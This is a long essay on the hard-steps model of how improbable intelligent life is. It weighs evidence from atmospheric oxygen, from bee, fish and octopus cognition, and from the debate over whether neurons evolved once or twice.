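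Researchers also disagree about whether observers elsewhere would need the same steps. According to a letter in Inference, Lineweaver seemed to accept the low estimate for Earth but denied that it showed intelligent life is rare, because evolution elsewhere might not go through our major transitions. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues replied that if there were a much easier route to intelligence, most observers would have taken it, and we should expect to find it in our own past. Their reply assumes that humans are typical observers.

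### Were the steps improbable, or only late?

In a February 2025 paper in *Science Advances*, Mills and colleagues proposed that there may have been no hard steps, and that humans came late because Earth's environment could not support them earlier. They claimed to offer a testable alternative, not to have refuted Carter.

Biologists often treat an event as improbable if it seems to have happened only once. John Barrow and Frank Tipler made uniqueness a test for hard steps in *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986). Mills and colleagues gave three reasons other than improbability why only one origin might be visible today.

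An innovation may look unique because its other origins left no survivors. The biologist Geerat Vermeij found that apparently unique innovations are significantly more likely than repeated ones to date from before 540 million years ago, as we would expect if time destroys the evidence. He also studied recent innovations that had evolved repeatedly, such as a tooth on the shells of predatory sea snails. Of the groups that had acquired one and left fossils, between 50 and 75 per cent contained five species or fewer, and groups that small can easily disappear.

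The ancestors of plants and algae, for example, acquired photosynthesis by taking in bacteria over a billion years ago, and biologists long treated this as a unique event. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar with different bacteria only 90 to 140 million years ago. It has just three known photosynthetic species. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly not know about this second origin.

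The first lineage to make a breakthrough may also have prevented others from repeating it by taking the available resources. Early photosynthesising bacteria, for example, might have outcompeted any rivals before they had fully evolved the necessary chemistry. Or the breakthrough may have destroyed the conditions that made it possible. Life probably began in an atmosphere without oxygen, and some of its descendants later added large amounts of oxygen to it.

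These explanations weaken the inference that a step was improbable because it happened only once, but they don't establish that the steps were easy. If an early success blocks later attempts, we will find one origin whether the step was easy or hard, so we can't judge its difficulty from the number of origins. Lost lineages would mean that a step was easier than it looks, but they may never have existed. *Paulinella* is good evidence of a second origin for one innovation, but we have nothing comparable for the origin of complex cells or of life.

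### Oxygen and the missing time

Mills and colleagues also had to explain why the steps took so long if they were not improbable. Their main explanation was a lack of oxygen. The atmosphere had almost none until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, when about half of Earth's history had passed, and it did not settle near its present level until about 400 million years ago. Judging by the highest permanent human settlements, people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of the present level. On these figures, humans could have lived on Earth for only the last 9 per cent of its history, so they did not arrive very late.

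This is a direct answer to Carter, who could not think of a reason for a long delay. But a delay shortens the time available for the later steps without making those steps easy. Carter discussed this case in his 2007 paper. If a lack of oxygen had kept the planet unsuitable until less than a billion years ago, and it will remain suitable for another billion, the time available would be about 2 billion years and humans would have arrived about halfway through. The estimate would then return to his original one or two hard steps.

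Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had tested a similar case. They assumed that vertebrates could not evolve on land until oxygen rose 800 million years ago, and that human intelligence could not evolve until those vertebrates appeared 340 million years ago. The shorter waits made fast rates more plausible, but they still assigned more than 60 per cent probability to rates that gave observers a chance of evolving below 1 in 10¹². This result depends on the same wide range of starting assumptions as before, so it shows only that late oxygen does not rule out extreme luck.

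Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Life Without Hard Steps?*, which he updated after the paper's publication in 2025. He granted that any one of the known steps might have had to wait for the environment, but he thought the alternative failed to explain why the intervals between major steps are similar to one another and to the time that Earth has left. The hard-steps model predicts this pattern, whereas without hard steps it seemed to him "a remarkable coincidence". He added that if even one step was hard, Carter's model still applies to the time left after subtracting the environmental delays.

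The match with the time remaining modestly supports the model. The even spacing is much weaker support, because the model predicts that the gaps will be equal when averaged over many planets but vary widely on any one planet. Five random points in 5.5 billion years leave six gaps, with the shortest averaging about 0.15 billion years and the longest about 2.2 billion. The chance that all six last at least half a billion years is only about 2 per cent.

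Mills and colleagues drew up their own list of five candidates and put the shortest gap at 0.5 to 0.6 billion years and the longest at 1.1 to 1.4 billion. This spacing is, if anything, more regular than we would expect from the model. One likely reason is that people had the spacing in mind when they drew up the lists.

Astronomers may be able to test the two views by looking for oxygen-rich atmospheres on sufficiently old Earth-like planets. These atmospheres should be common if Mills and colleagues are right, and rare if oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a hard step.

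Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggested another test, using red dwarfs, which are small stars that burn for about a trillion years. The chance of completing n hard steps grows as the nth power of the time available, so a planet that stayed habitable 200 times as long as Earth would have a chance 40,000 times higher with two hard steps, and over a billion times higher with four. If planets around red dwarfs were as suitable for life as Earth, nearly all observers should live there. The model therefore predicts that something makes these planets far less suitable.

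### The date of the first animals

The first animals made every later waypoint possible, but their date doesn't show that they were hard to evolve. If they were the fifth of six hard steps, the model places them on average 3.9 billion years into a habitable period of 5.5 billion. They actually appeared about 3.8 billion years into it, assuming 1.1 billion years remain. That is close, but a random point would often fall near that date too, and so would an easy step that had to wait for oxygen.

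The environmental explanation depends on how much oxygen the first animals needed. Biologists estimate from the physiology of living species that the minimum was 0.1 to 1 per cent of the present level. According to Mills and colleagues, oxygen passed this threshold hundreds of millions of years before animals appear in the fossil record in some reconstructions. In others, it stayed near or below the threshold until about the time animals evolved.

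The two reconstructions imply very different waits for animals. If there was enough oxygen 1.4 billion years ago, animals took about 800 million years to appear, which is about what we would expect of a hard step. If there was not enough until 650 million years ago, they took only 50 million. Assuming that the appearances of animals and humans are the two steps after that date that might have been hard, the short wait would favour an easy origin of animals over a hard one by about six to one.

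Experiments have not settled the question. Biologists grew clusters of yeast cells, a simple model of a many-celled body, without oxygen and at 27 and 72 per cent of today's oxygen level. The clusters grew significantly larger without oxygen and at 72 per cent, but changed much less at 27 per cent. A little oxygen might therefore have held back large bodies even after there was enough to breathe. Mills and colleagues cautioned that the ancestors of animals, unlike yeast, probably had moving hairs that could stir oxygen-rich water around them.

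A late rise in oxygen might also have depended on luck. Carter adopted Schopf's suggestion that it was largely a by-product of the evolution of sex, which Carter counted as a hard step. Sexual reproduction would have allowed many new forms of life to evolve, some of which caused more carbon to be buried, leaving less to combine with oxygen. Animals could then have appeared quickly once there was enough oxygen, even though the rise in oxygen resulted from an improbable event.

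Mills and colleagues doubted that the rise of oxygen to modern levels required improbable events. They thought it may have been only a matter of time once bacteria had begun to produce oxygen by photosynthesis. They accepted that if the rise did depend on improbable geological events, a version of the hard-steps model would survive, with those events replacing the biological ones.

Better dates would help to settle how long animals had to wait, but a second origin would be far stronger evidence that a step was easy. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues included this possibility in their model. If a step has an expected waiting time β, the chance that it happens again in another lineage within a time τ is:

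1 − e^(−τ/β)

Suppose another lineage had 500 million years in which to make the same step. Its chance of succeeding is 63 per cent if the expected waiting time was also 500 million years, but 1 in 2,000 if the expected waiting time was 1,000 billion years. Finding a second origin would therefore favour the shorter waiting time by more than 1,000 to one. By comparison, the 100 million years between the first animals and early fish favour an easy step by only about three to one.

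## Did insects, fish and octopuses reach their cognition independently?

A second, independent origin of cognition is the best evidence that its evolution didn't depend on rare luck that observer selection hides, because our existence guarantees only the origin in our own lineage. The philosopher Rachell Powell made the same point on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast *Mindscape*.

Cognitive abilities below the human level that evolved more than once can be evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve, even though human intelligence evolved only once. Shulman and Bostrom treated the probability that intelligence is hard to evolve as the sum of the probabilities of each particular way it could be hard. One of these is that complex learning, memory and tool use were a major barrier. If other lineages also evolved these abilities, that possibility becomes less probable, which lowers the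 total.

Whether they did cross it depends on how these animals are related to us and on what they can do.

### How the animals are related

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike animal, and some biologists think it had no brain at all. Insects and earthworms descend from it too. In simplified form, the relevant part of the family tree looks like this:

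- **The wormlike ancestor**
  - **Vertebrates**
    - Ray-finned fish, which include most living fish
    - Lobe-finned fish, whose descendants include all land vertebrates, and so humans
  - **The branch containing arthropods and molluscs**
    - Arthropods, which include insects
    - Molluscs, which include octopuses

Insects and octopuses are more closely related to each other than either is to humans. But their last common ancestor was also a simple animal that lived more than 500 million years ago, so they could still have evolved complex brains separately.

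Most living fish are our distant cousins, not our ancestors. The line leading to trout split from the line leading to humans more than 400 million years ago, and trout have been evolving ever since. Both lines descend from early vertebrates, and biologists work out what those animals could do by comparing their living descendants. If all the major branches of vertebrates share an ability, it probably goes back to their common ancestor. If only apes and one family of fish have it, it probably evolved at least twice.

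What a fish's cognitive ability is evidence of depends on when the ability evolved. If the fish inherited it from early vertebrates, our ancestors had it too, and its presence in our past may be an effect of observer selection. If it evolved later, among the fish, then it evolved independently of ours. But those fish already had a vertebrate brain, so their case isn't evidence of how hard it was to evolve one.

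### What bees can learn

Some of the most striking evidence of insect cognition comes from bees. In *The concepts of 'sameness' and 'difference' in an insect* (2001), Giurfa, Zhang, Jenett and their colleagues reported that honeybees can learn a rule about how two things are related, whatever the things look like. Lee's short news report, *same difference* (2001), describes the set-up. A bee met a sample, such as a colour, at the entrance to a Y-shaped maze. Each arm of the maze carried another stimulus, and the bee found sugar only if it chose the arm whose stimulus matched the sample.

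A bee could do well in training by memorising which colours went together, so the experimenters tested the bees with new stimuli. The bees still chose the match. They even transferred the rule from one sense to another, for instance from smells to colours. *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*, a review of animal learning, reports that nobody had shown such a transfer even in non-human primates.

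Researchers disagree about how bees solve concept-learning tasks. *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network inspired by the insect brain* describes a small artificial network that can learn sameness and difference too, although many researchers had associated such learning with the mammalian neocortex. *High-Speed Videography Reveals How Honeybees Can Turn a Spatial Concept Learning Task Into a Simple Discrimination Task* examines a different task, in which bees had to learn a spatial rule. The bees made stereotyped flight movements and inspected the parts of each pattern in sequence, so they may not have needed the rule. Giurfa (2021), in *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees*, argued that no such low-level strategy can explain the experiments on sameness and difference.

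The sceptics' explanation would not undermine the claim that insect cognition is easy to evolve. If a small, simple circuit can learn sameness, evolution needs less luck to find one. But the explanation would weaken the impression that bees have evolved much of what human thought requires.

Bumblebees can also learn to handle unfamiliar objects. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) builds on experiments in which bees learned to pull strings and roll balls for a reward, some without another bee to copy. Bees that had watched a demonstrator roll a ball improved on what they had seen by using a ball closer to the goal.

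Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues (2023), in *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning*, gave bumblebees a box with a clear lid. Bees could push a red tab to rotate the lid and expose a drop of sugar solution. In two colonies without a trained demonstrator, 13 bees learned to open the box within 12 days. The 2024 experiment added a blue tab that blocked the red one, so a bee had to push the blue tab aside, for no reward, before it could push the red tab and reach the sugar.

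No bee solved this version alone. Two colonies had access to closed boxes for 3 hours a day over 12 days, and a third had access over 24 days. Only one bee pushed a single blue tab fully aside, and it did not go on to solve the box. Even the demonstrators needed about two days of training, and they would not touch the blue tab until the experimenters put a temporary reward under it.

The experimenters then paired 15 untrained bees with demonstrators. Five learned to open the box after at most about 13 hours with a demonstrator, without ever receiving a reward for pushing the blue tab. Only two of the five later opened ten or more boxes by themselves.

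Bridges and colleagues suggested that the bees could have succeeded without understanding the box or deliberately imitating anyone. Some demonstrators pushed the two tabs in separate movements, while others squeezed between them in a single movement. All five successful learners had watched squeezers. A bee that followed close behind a squeezer made much the same movement and reached the sugar moments later, so it could have linked the movement with the reward. The sample is too small to establish this. Ten of the 15 bees had squeezing demonstrators, so all five successes would have fallen among those ten about one time in twelve even if the technique made no difference.

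These results show that bees can learn a relation between stimuli, invent a one-step solution and pick up a two-step solution from another bee. Bees seem unable to invent the two-step solution, at least within a bumblebee's foraging life, which averaged about eight days in one study. But they are a late and unusually social branch of the insects, so we can't infer from these results what the first insects could do.

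### What fish do with mirrors

The best-known claim about fish cognition concerns the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off other fish. Masanori Kohda and colleagues gave it the mark test by putting a coloured mark on its throat, where it could see the mark only in a mirror. Fish that had seen the mark in the mirror scraped their throats against the bottom of the tank, as if to remove it. They did not do this without a mirror or when the mark was transparent. In 2023 the same group concluded that cleaner wrasse recognise their own faces in a mirror, as humans do.

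Critics argue that a mark that looks like a parasite may make cleaner wrasse scrape themselves even if they have no concept of self, because they find food by spotting small marks on the skin of other fish. In *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, a 2025 review of research on animal minds, Barton and Barrett say only that fish can use their reflections to guide behaviour directed at their own bodies. They suspect that nobody can settle whether such an animal has a self-concept, because some other explanation of its behaviour always seems to remain.

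Even if Kohda's reading is correct, the wrasse would not be evidence about early fish. It is a ray-finned fish, and its last common ancestor with the apes lived more than 400 million years ago. Most monkeys fail the mark test, so wrasse and apes probably did not both inherit the ability to pass it.

Some researchers think the common ancestor of vertebrates already had considerable cognitive abilities. According to Barton and Barrett, Zegni Triki and colleagues propose that fish, reptiles, birds and mammals may have similar amounts of cognition, and that their brains differ in size mainly because they sense and move in different ways. If so, much of what modern fish can do may be as old as the vertebrates. Our own ancestors would then have had the same abilities, so those abilities would be poor evidence for the waypoint argument. Barton and Barrett reject the proposal because they do not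 think cognition can be separated from sensing and moving.

Fish are the weakest of the three examples of independently evolved cognition. We probably also inherited the ancient parts of their cognition, and the parts that evolved later, such as the wrasse's behaviour in front of a mirror, started from a brain much like the one our ancestors had.

### What octopuses can do

Shulman and Bostrom credited octopuses with memory, visual communication and tool use, and with more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles. The best-known example of tool use is the veined octopus, which collects coconut shell halves, carries them across the sea floor and later fits them together as a shelter. The shells are awkward to carry and of little use on the way, which suggests some kind of preparation for a later need. A hermit crab also carries its shelter but lives in it all the time, whereas the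 octopus assembles its shelter only when it stops.

Most of this evidence comes from watching octopuses in the wild, where researchers can't control what the animals have already learned. Experiments on cuttlefish, close relatives of octopuses, are more tightly controlled. When cuttlefish can choose between food now and better food later, they wait for the better food, in some cases for about two minutes.

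Octopuses have far more neurons than insects. The insect figures below come from Shulman and Bostrom, and the others are commonly quoted estimates.

| Animal | Approximate number of neurons |
|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 100,000 |
| Ant | 250,000 |
| Honeybee | Just under 1 million |
| Zebrafish | 10 million |
| Octopus | 500 million |
| Human | 86 billion |

We can't treat these neuron counts as a scale of intelligence. A zebrafish has about ten times as many neurons as a honeybee, but nobody has shown that it is ten times as clever, or explained what that would mean. Barton and Barrett compare using neuron counts this way to judging an engine's design by counting its cylinders. The octopus figure is especially hard to interpret because most of an octopus's neurons are in clusters in its arms, and a severed arm keeps exploring its surroundings in complex ways.

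### How many times did complex brains evolve?

Barton and Barrett are sceptical about much of the research on animal minds, but they accept that complex, centralised brains evolved independently in three lineages: the chordates (the group that includes vertebrates), the arthropods and the cephalopods (octopuses, squid and their relatives). They link this to movement because all three lineages contain animals that move in fast and complicated ways. Powell named the same lineages in her interview and thought the arthropods came first. Humans are chordates, so human observers did not need arthropods or cephalopods as ancestors.

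How many times brains evolved depends on what we call a brain. Nervous systems range from loose nets of cells through small clusters to large brains, and Powell doubted that a cluster becomes a brain at any natural point. The dates also depend on the definition. The nautilus, a cephalopod that still lives in a shell, has a simple ring of nervous tissue around its gullet, and the first cephalopods probably had something similar. The vampire squid, a deep-sea relative of the octopuses, has a fairly small and smooth brain, so the folded brains of some octopuses probably evolved later still.

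The cognition of living octopuses is much younger than their split from our ancestors, and may be less than 200 million years old. Such a late origin would be a problem for an argument based on age, but an argument from repetition requires only that octopus cognition evolved separately from ours.

Cognition in separate lineages may not have evolved fully independently, because animals affect each other's evolution. According to Powell, arthropods were formidable predators before vertebrates had heads, and they set off evolutionary arms races. If our ancestors evolved brains only because arthropods hunted them, the evolution of observers may have depended on arthropod brains, even though observers didn't inherit them. Observer selection would then guarantee that we find such brains in the fossil record, just as it guarantees that we find our own ancestors. This dependence is probably weak,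 since other predators might have had the same effect, but we can't rule it out.

Many biologists think that pressure from predatory fish led the ancestors of octopuses to lose their shells and rely on more flexible behaviour. If so, vertebrates, which observers needed in order to evolve, would have made clever octopuses more likely. But predators can only make a better brain useful to their prey, not provide a workable design for one. If such designs were extremely rare, we would expect the hunted molluscs to have grown thicker shells or died out.

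### What two successes are worth

The following illustration uses invented numbers to show how much two independent successes could tell us. Suppose that 20 lineages outside human ancestry each had the same chance q of evolving a complex brain, and that exactly 2 of them did. There are 190 ways to choose 2 lineages from 20, so the probability of this result is:

P(2 successes in 20) = 190 × q² × (1 − q)¹⁸

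If q is 0.1, the probability is about 0.29. If q is 0.001, it is about 0.00019. Two successes therefore favour the higher chance by about 1,500 to 1. The ratio changes quickly with the number of successes:

| Successes among the 20 lineages | Likelihood ratio for 0.1 over 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 14 |
| 2 | 1,500 |
| 3 | 170,000 |

The number of lineages is a guess, and our estimate of how easily complex brains evolve depends on it. If there had been 200 candidates instead of 20, two successes would be far too few for a chance of 0.1, and they would favour 0.001 over 0.1 by more than 90,000 to 1. The best fit would be 0.01. But a chance of one in ten billion would still fit very badly, since two successes would then have a probability of about 2 in 10¹⁶. The case against extreme difficulty therefore hardly depends on how many lineages we count.

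The assumption that the lineages were independent is more important. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that they all shared some advantage that raised q to 0.1, and that without it q would have been 0.001. The two successes would then favour the easy hypothesis by only about 94 to 1, down from 1,500. The ratio could not exceed 100 to 1 even if success without the advantage were practically impossible. Very large ratios like those above are therefore justified only if we are very confident that the lineages had nothing important in common. All of them inherited at least some genes, and probably nerve cells, from the wormlike ancestor.

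The calculation also assumes that an arthropod and a cephalopod succeeded at the same thing. Barton and Barrett question this assumption in their review.

### Did they converge on the same thing?

Barton and Barrett think psychologists usually misunderstand what it means for two species to have evolved the same cognitive ability. Psychologists take it to mean that both animals form inner representations of the world and manipulate them in similar ways, whatever their bodies are like. Researchers look in crows and octopuses for abilities that humans are known to have, such as planning or self-control, and treat each animal's eyes, limbs and way of life as distractions to be removed. Barton and Barrett think that removing them would leave nothing that deserves to be called cognition.

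They support this with experiments on human infants and other primates. In a standard test, a baby watches someone hide a toy in a new place but may keep reaching for the old one. A baby who fails can pass if experimenters attach weights to its arms or stand it up, which is odd if the test measures a stored idea of where the toy is. In another experiment, three primate species watched sleight-of-hand tricks, and their ability to predict the outcome depended partly on whether they had opposable thumbs.

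Octopuses fit the standard view even less well. They are mostly solitary and die young, whereas the clever vertebrates they are often compared with tend to live long lives in social groups. Cephalopods with larger brains don't tend to have more social lives either. Barton and Barrett conclude that similar selection pressures have not produced very similar intelligence here. They accept "convergence at the level of behaviour" but expect the processes behind it to differ.

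One reply is that a shared function is enough. Bird wings and bat wings have different structures, but both are evidence that flight can evolve. Powell made a similar point about burial. Ants dispose of their dead, as Neanderthals did, and she thought protection from disease might be the evolutionary explanation for both practices, although only the Neanderthals could have had beliefs about an afterlife. On this view, an octopus that solves problems is evidence that problem-solving can evolve, even if it solves them by unfamiliar means.

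Another reply is that species differ less when the tests are fair. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* argues that several animals can apply a matching rule to new stimuli once experimenters adapt the task to each species. The review does not settle whether they use a concept or simpler associations. Barton and Barrett would reject that choice because they regard associative learning as one of the ways animals come to behave intelligently, not as an alternative to cognition.

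How much Barton and Barrett's criticism weakens the waypoint argument depends on what the argument is meant to show. To show that evolution can produce animals that learn rules, use tools and solve new problems without extraordinary luck, the behaviour is enough, and they accept that it occurs. Different mechanisms may even strengthen the case. Under Shulman and Bostrom's Hard Intelligence hypothesis, workable designs are rare, and two lineages that evolved flexible behaviour through different designs are better evidence against this than two that share a design.

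We would need to know much more about the mechanisms behind these animals' cognition to show that they were on a path that could lead to human intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrated their warning about octopus brains with chess programs, which beat people at chess but which programmers cannot easily adapt to anything else. The more an octopus's mind differs from a vertebrate's, the more routes to flexible behaviour there seem to be, and the less we can learn from the octopus about the route our own ancestors took.

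## Could the luck lie in what all these animals inherited?

Insects, octopuses and vertebrates may have evolved complex brains separately, but all three descend from the same wormlike animal. Their success is evidence that complex brains evolve easily from such an animal, but not that the animal itself was easy to evolve. Humans descend from it too, so observers would find it in their past however rare such animals are.

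In the earlier illustration with two successes among 20 lineages, a 1 per cent chance that the lineages shared some crucial advantage cut the support for an easy path from about 1,500 to 1 to about 94 to 1. That chance should reflect how common the advantage is on planets with observers. Even if the advantage requires extraordinary luck, it could be far more common there than on planets with worms in general. Suppose that only one worm-bearing planet in a million has the advantage, and that observers are 100 million times as common on planets that have it. Then 99 per cent of observers live on such planets. They should expect two successes in 20 almost as strongly if complex brains need a one-in-a-million ancestor as if complex brains can evolve from any worm, so the support for an easy path falls to about 1 to 1.

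### The example of eyes

Shulman and Bostrom explained this worry by comparing brains with eyes. Image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, according to Mills and colleagues, and the biologist Ernst Mayr concluded that evolving them was "not at all improbable". Vertebrates and octopuses both have camera eyes, in which a lens focuses an image on a light-sensitive surface. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris (2022) points out that their common ancestor had at most a simple eye-spot.

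But all these lineages inherited some of what they needed to build eyes. Animals detect light with opsins, proteins that change shape when light strikes them. According to a University of Utah lecture on the evolution of eyes, several kinds of light-sensitive protein exist in nature, yet all animals that see use opsins. Many of them also share PAX6, a gene that switches on other genes as an eye develops. Quiring and colleagues found it active in both mammals and insects. They wrote in *Science* in 1994 that the traditional view that eyes had separate origins "has to be reconsidered", as quoted in the University of New Mexico's *Evolution of visual systems*.

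A 1995 experiment gives some idea of how much animals' eyes have in common. Georg Halder, Patrick Callaerts and Walter Gehring switched on the mouse version of PAX6 in parts of a fruit fly larva that do not normally form eyes, and eye tissue grew there. The tissue was that of a fly's compound eye, not a mouse's eye, because the mouse gene could start the process but the fly's own genes determined what it produced.

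According to Shulman and Bostrom, the common ancestor of all animals with eyes already had opsins and PAX6. If either had needed extraordinary luck to evolve, we could not tell from the 40 times eyes evolved later. Similarly, they suggested that some obscure genetic or physiological mechanism in the ancestor of humans and octopuses might have been both essential to later intelligence and extremely improbable.

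We have no particular reason to think that opsins needed such luck. Animals may all use them because their common ancestor did, since a lineage that already has a good light detector gains little by evolving another. Conway Morris reports camera-like eyes even in single-celled organisms, which aren't animals, so at least the optical design doesn't depend on what animals inherited from that ancestor. The closest comparable evidence for brains would be a second origin of neurons.

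### Did neurons evolve once or twice?

Comb jellies are the main reason to doubt that nervous systems evolved only once. These transparent marine predators, which swim by beating rows of tiny hairs, have nerves and muscles. Sponges lack both, as do placozoans, which are small, flat, blob-like animals. Jellyfish and their relatives have neurons, and so do bilaterians, the large group that includes insects, octopuses and humans.

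How many times neurons evolved depends partly on the order in which these groups branched off. The table assumes that placozoans branched off after both sponges and comb jellies.

| First group to branch off | If neurons evolved once | If neurons evolved twice |
|---|---|---|
| Sponges | Placozoans lost them | Comb jellies evolved their own; no group lost them |
| Comb jellies | Sponges and placozoans both lost them | Comb jellies evolved their own; no group lost them |

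Throughout the twentieth century, biologists were confident that sponges were the first animals to branch off. In 2008, Casey Dunn and colleagues compared 150 genes from 77 species and found that comb jellies branched off first, as described in *Toward a genomic understanding of the tree of life*. Dunn's group called the result provisional. Moroz and Kohn (2016), in *Independent origins of neurons and synapses*, note that it rested on only two sponge species.

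Dozens of later papers have supported one side or the other. The question is hard to settle because, according to Scientific American's *What were the first animals*, the first two branches may have separated within five million years of each other, some 600 million years ago. Few genetic changes accumulated in so short a time, and later changes have overwritten many of those. Antonis Rokas and colleagues found in 2021 that the answer could depend on which non-animals researchers included for comparison.

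In *Ancient gene linkages support ctenophores as sister to other animals*, Schultz, Haddock and colleagues (2023) instead compared which genes sit together on the same chromosome. If two chromosomes fuse and their genes mix, later evolution is very unlikely to separate them again. The researchers found several such fusions that sponges share with jellyfish and bilaterians. Comb jellies and the single-celled relatives of animals lack them, which suggests that comb jellies branched off before the fusions happened.

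To check that these groups of genes were not coincidences, Schultz and colleagues randomly shuffled the genes of every species and counted how often groups of the same size appeared. Copley (2025), in *Sponges, ctenophores, and the statistical significance of syntenies*, objected that this treats the species as unrelated, although animals inherited much of their gene order from shared ancestors. He added an imaginary species that was an exact copy of a sea anemone. The copy contained no new information, yet the shuffling test then made the real groups look more significant. Using a different test, he argued that three of the proposed fusions should be dropped from the comparison with one single-celled relative and one from the comparison with another. Schultz stands by the original result.

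In November 2025, Steenwyk and King (2025) cautiously favoured sponges in *Integrative phylogenomics positions sponges at the root of the animal tree*, after running 785 tests on new and published data. Dunn and colleagues then found that the unequal numbers of sponges and comb jellies had biased one of the scores, and that the software had mishandled one step of the analysis. Both authors asked *Science* to withdraw the paper, and the journal's editor-in-chief did so in February 2026, as Thorp (2026) explains in *Retraction of Research Article*. Dunn says the corrected data strongly favour comb jellies.

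The retraction removes one argument for sponges, but others remain. *Exploring genome gene content and morphological analysis to test recalcitrant nodes*, which compares animals by the genes they possess, also found strong support for sponges. I will be surprised if anyone settles the matter soon, and even settling it would not establish how many times neurons evolved.

Counting the changes in the table favors two origins if comb jellies branched off first, and favors neither one nor two if sponges did. But counting treats gaining neurons and losing them as equally likely, which is the point in dispute. If neurons need extraordinary luck to evolve, two losses are far more probable than a second gain. Someone who suspects that neurons were the improbable step can therefore accept either branching order and still conclude that they evolved once. We would need evidence from the neurons themselves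 to persuade that person otherwise.

### What comb-jelly neurons look like

In *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore adds insights*, Burkhardt, Colgren and colleagues (2023) imaged a young comb jelly, *Mnemiopsis leidyi*, layer by layer with an electron microscope and reconstructed five neurons from the nerve net beneath its skin. Neurons usually pass signals to one another across junctions called synapses. These five had no synapses between them and shared a single continuous membrane.

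The researchers found the same arrangement in smaller samples from two other animals. They also injected dye into one cell of a two-celled embryo. In the animal that grew from it, the dye marked only half the body, except in the nerve net, where it had reached neurons throughout. In the nineteenth century, Camillo Golgi believed that all nervous systems were continuous in this way. Santiago Ramón y Cajal thought they consisted of separate cells, and electron microscopes later proved him right about the animals biologists had studied.

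Burkhardt and colleagues concluded that the nerve nets of comb jellies might resemble those of jellyfish only superficially. *Syncytial nets vs. chemical signaling* adds that comb jellies have their own signalling peptides and lack some of the small transmitter molecules that other animals use. It treats these differences as support for a separate origin.

The fused net is weaker support than it looks. *Syncytial nets vs. chemical signaling* suggests that it probably evolved later as a specialisation, since some neurons in other animals also fuse. In that case, the ancestors of comb jellies could have had ordinary neurons. Jokura and Jékely (2026), in *Revisiting nerve nets*, describe a similar case in *Hydra*, a small relative of the jellyfish. Its inner nerve net has 20 neurons and no ordinary chemical synapses. Instead, neighbouring cells interlock through small protrusions. *Hydra* has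 plenty of synapses elsewhere, so unusual wiring can evidently evolve in a lineage that already has the usual kind.

Burkhardt and colleagues also cautioned that they had studied one species at an early stage of life. Comb-jelly neurons and those of other animals contain similar numbers of ion channels, the pores that let nerve cells carry electrical signals. If neurons did evolve twice, both lineages probably used parts inherited from earlier organisms, much as eyes used opsins.

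A confirmed second origin would still be strong evidence. If the ancestors of comb jellies had 100 million years to evolve neurons independently, their success would favour an expected wait of 100 million years over one of 100 billion by more than 600 to 1. So far, the only evidence for a second origin is anatomy and chemistry that fit two origins somewhat better than one. If they fit two origins five times better, they favour the shorter wait by about 3.5 to 1.

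### Did the ancestor already have a brain plan?

Even if neurons were easy to evolve, the worm may have had a rare and useful way of arranging them. In *Profiling by Image Registration Reveals Common Origin of Annelid Mushroom Bodies and Vertebrate Pallium* (2010), Raju Tomer and colleagues looked for signs of an inherited arrangement. Mushroom bodies are paired brain centres in insects and some worms, and insects use them to learn about smells. The pallium is the upper part of the vertebrate forebrain and includes the mammalian cortex.

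Tomer's group mapped the activity of many genes in different larvae of a marine ragworm, then aligned the images on a standard brain to see which genes were active in the same cells. The developing mushroom bodies and the developing pallium had much the same combination of active genes, arranged in a similar spatial pattern. The group concluded that both structures had evolved from a centre for processing sensory information in the common ancestor.

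Nicholas Strausfeld and Frank Hirth made a similar case in *Deep Homology of Arthropod Central Complex and Vertebrate Basal Ganglia* (2013). The central complex helps insects select actions, and the basal ganglia help vertebrates do the same. Strausfeld and Hirth argued that the two structures share an inherited genetic programme, based on similarities in how they develop, how their circuits connect and what goes wrong when they malfunction.

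If these researchers are right, insects and vertebrates enlarged two centres they had already inherited. A sceptic could say that evolving those centres was the hard part. Octopuses would not answer this objection, because they descend from the same ancestor as the ragworm and the insects.

PAX6 is a reason for caution about this kind of inference, since animals can use the same genes to build organs that evolved separately. José Martín-Durán and colleagues found a related problem in *Convergent evolution of bilaterian nerve cords* (2018). In vertebrates, flies and the ragworm, the same genes mark out similar bands along the main nerve cord, and many biologists had inferred that the common ancestor had such a cord. Martín-Durán's group looked for the bands in a wider range of animals, including ribbon worms, rotifers and brachiopods. None of the species they studied had the full pattern,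 not even *Owenia fusiformis*, a segmented worm like the ragworm, whose cord resembles those of flies and vertebrates. They concluded that the similar cords had probably evolved independently.

This result concerns nerve cords in the trunk, so it doesn't refute the claims about mushroom bodies or the central complex. But it suggests that similar gene activity in three commonly used laboratory animals is a poor basis for reconstructing an ancestor.

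More recently, Jokura and Jékely have argued that the scattered nerve nets of some living animals are often advanced systems suited to particular bodies. Biologists have often taken these nets as a reason to think the ancestor had a simple, scattered net too. The two also argue that neurons may have been grouped into clusters and bundles earlier than many biologists suppose. They think the scattered arrangement in acoels, flatworm-like animals that often feature in this debate, evolved later. An acorn worm's net looks diffuse under a general stain, yet its different types of neuron occupy distinct regions.

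An ancestor with some central organisation is therefore plausible, but a small sensory centre is much simpler than the brain of a bee or an octopus. Many of the worm's descendants, such as clams, never evolved complex brains, so whatever they inherited from it was not enough by itself to produce one.

### An ancestor that was easy to build on

The inherited trait that mattered may have been less visible than a brain centre. In his slides, Shulman listed the possibility that observer selection had picked out a common ancestor whose brain architecture was "easily extensible". An architecture is extensible if later evolution can keep adding neurons and getting useful new abilities from them. In one that isn't, extra neurons might use resources without adding useful abilities, or might disrupt what the existing ones did.

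Natural selection could not have favoured extensibility for the benefit of brains that evolved hundreds of millions of years later. The worm had very few neurons and gained nothing from a design that would also work with 500 million. If few of the designs that suit a worm are extensible, the worm had one by luck, and that luck would have had no visible effect at the time.

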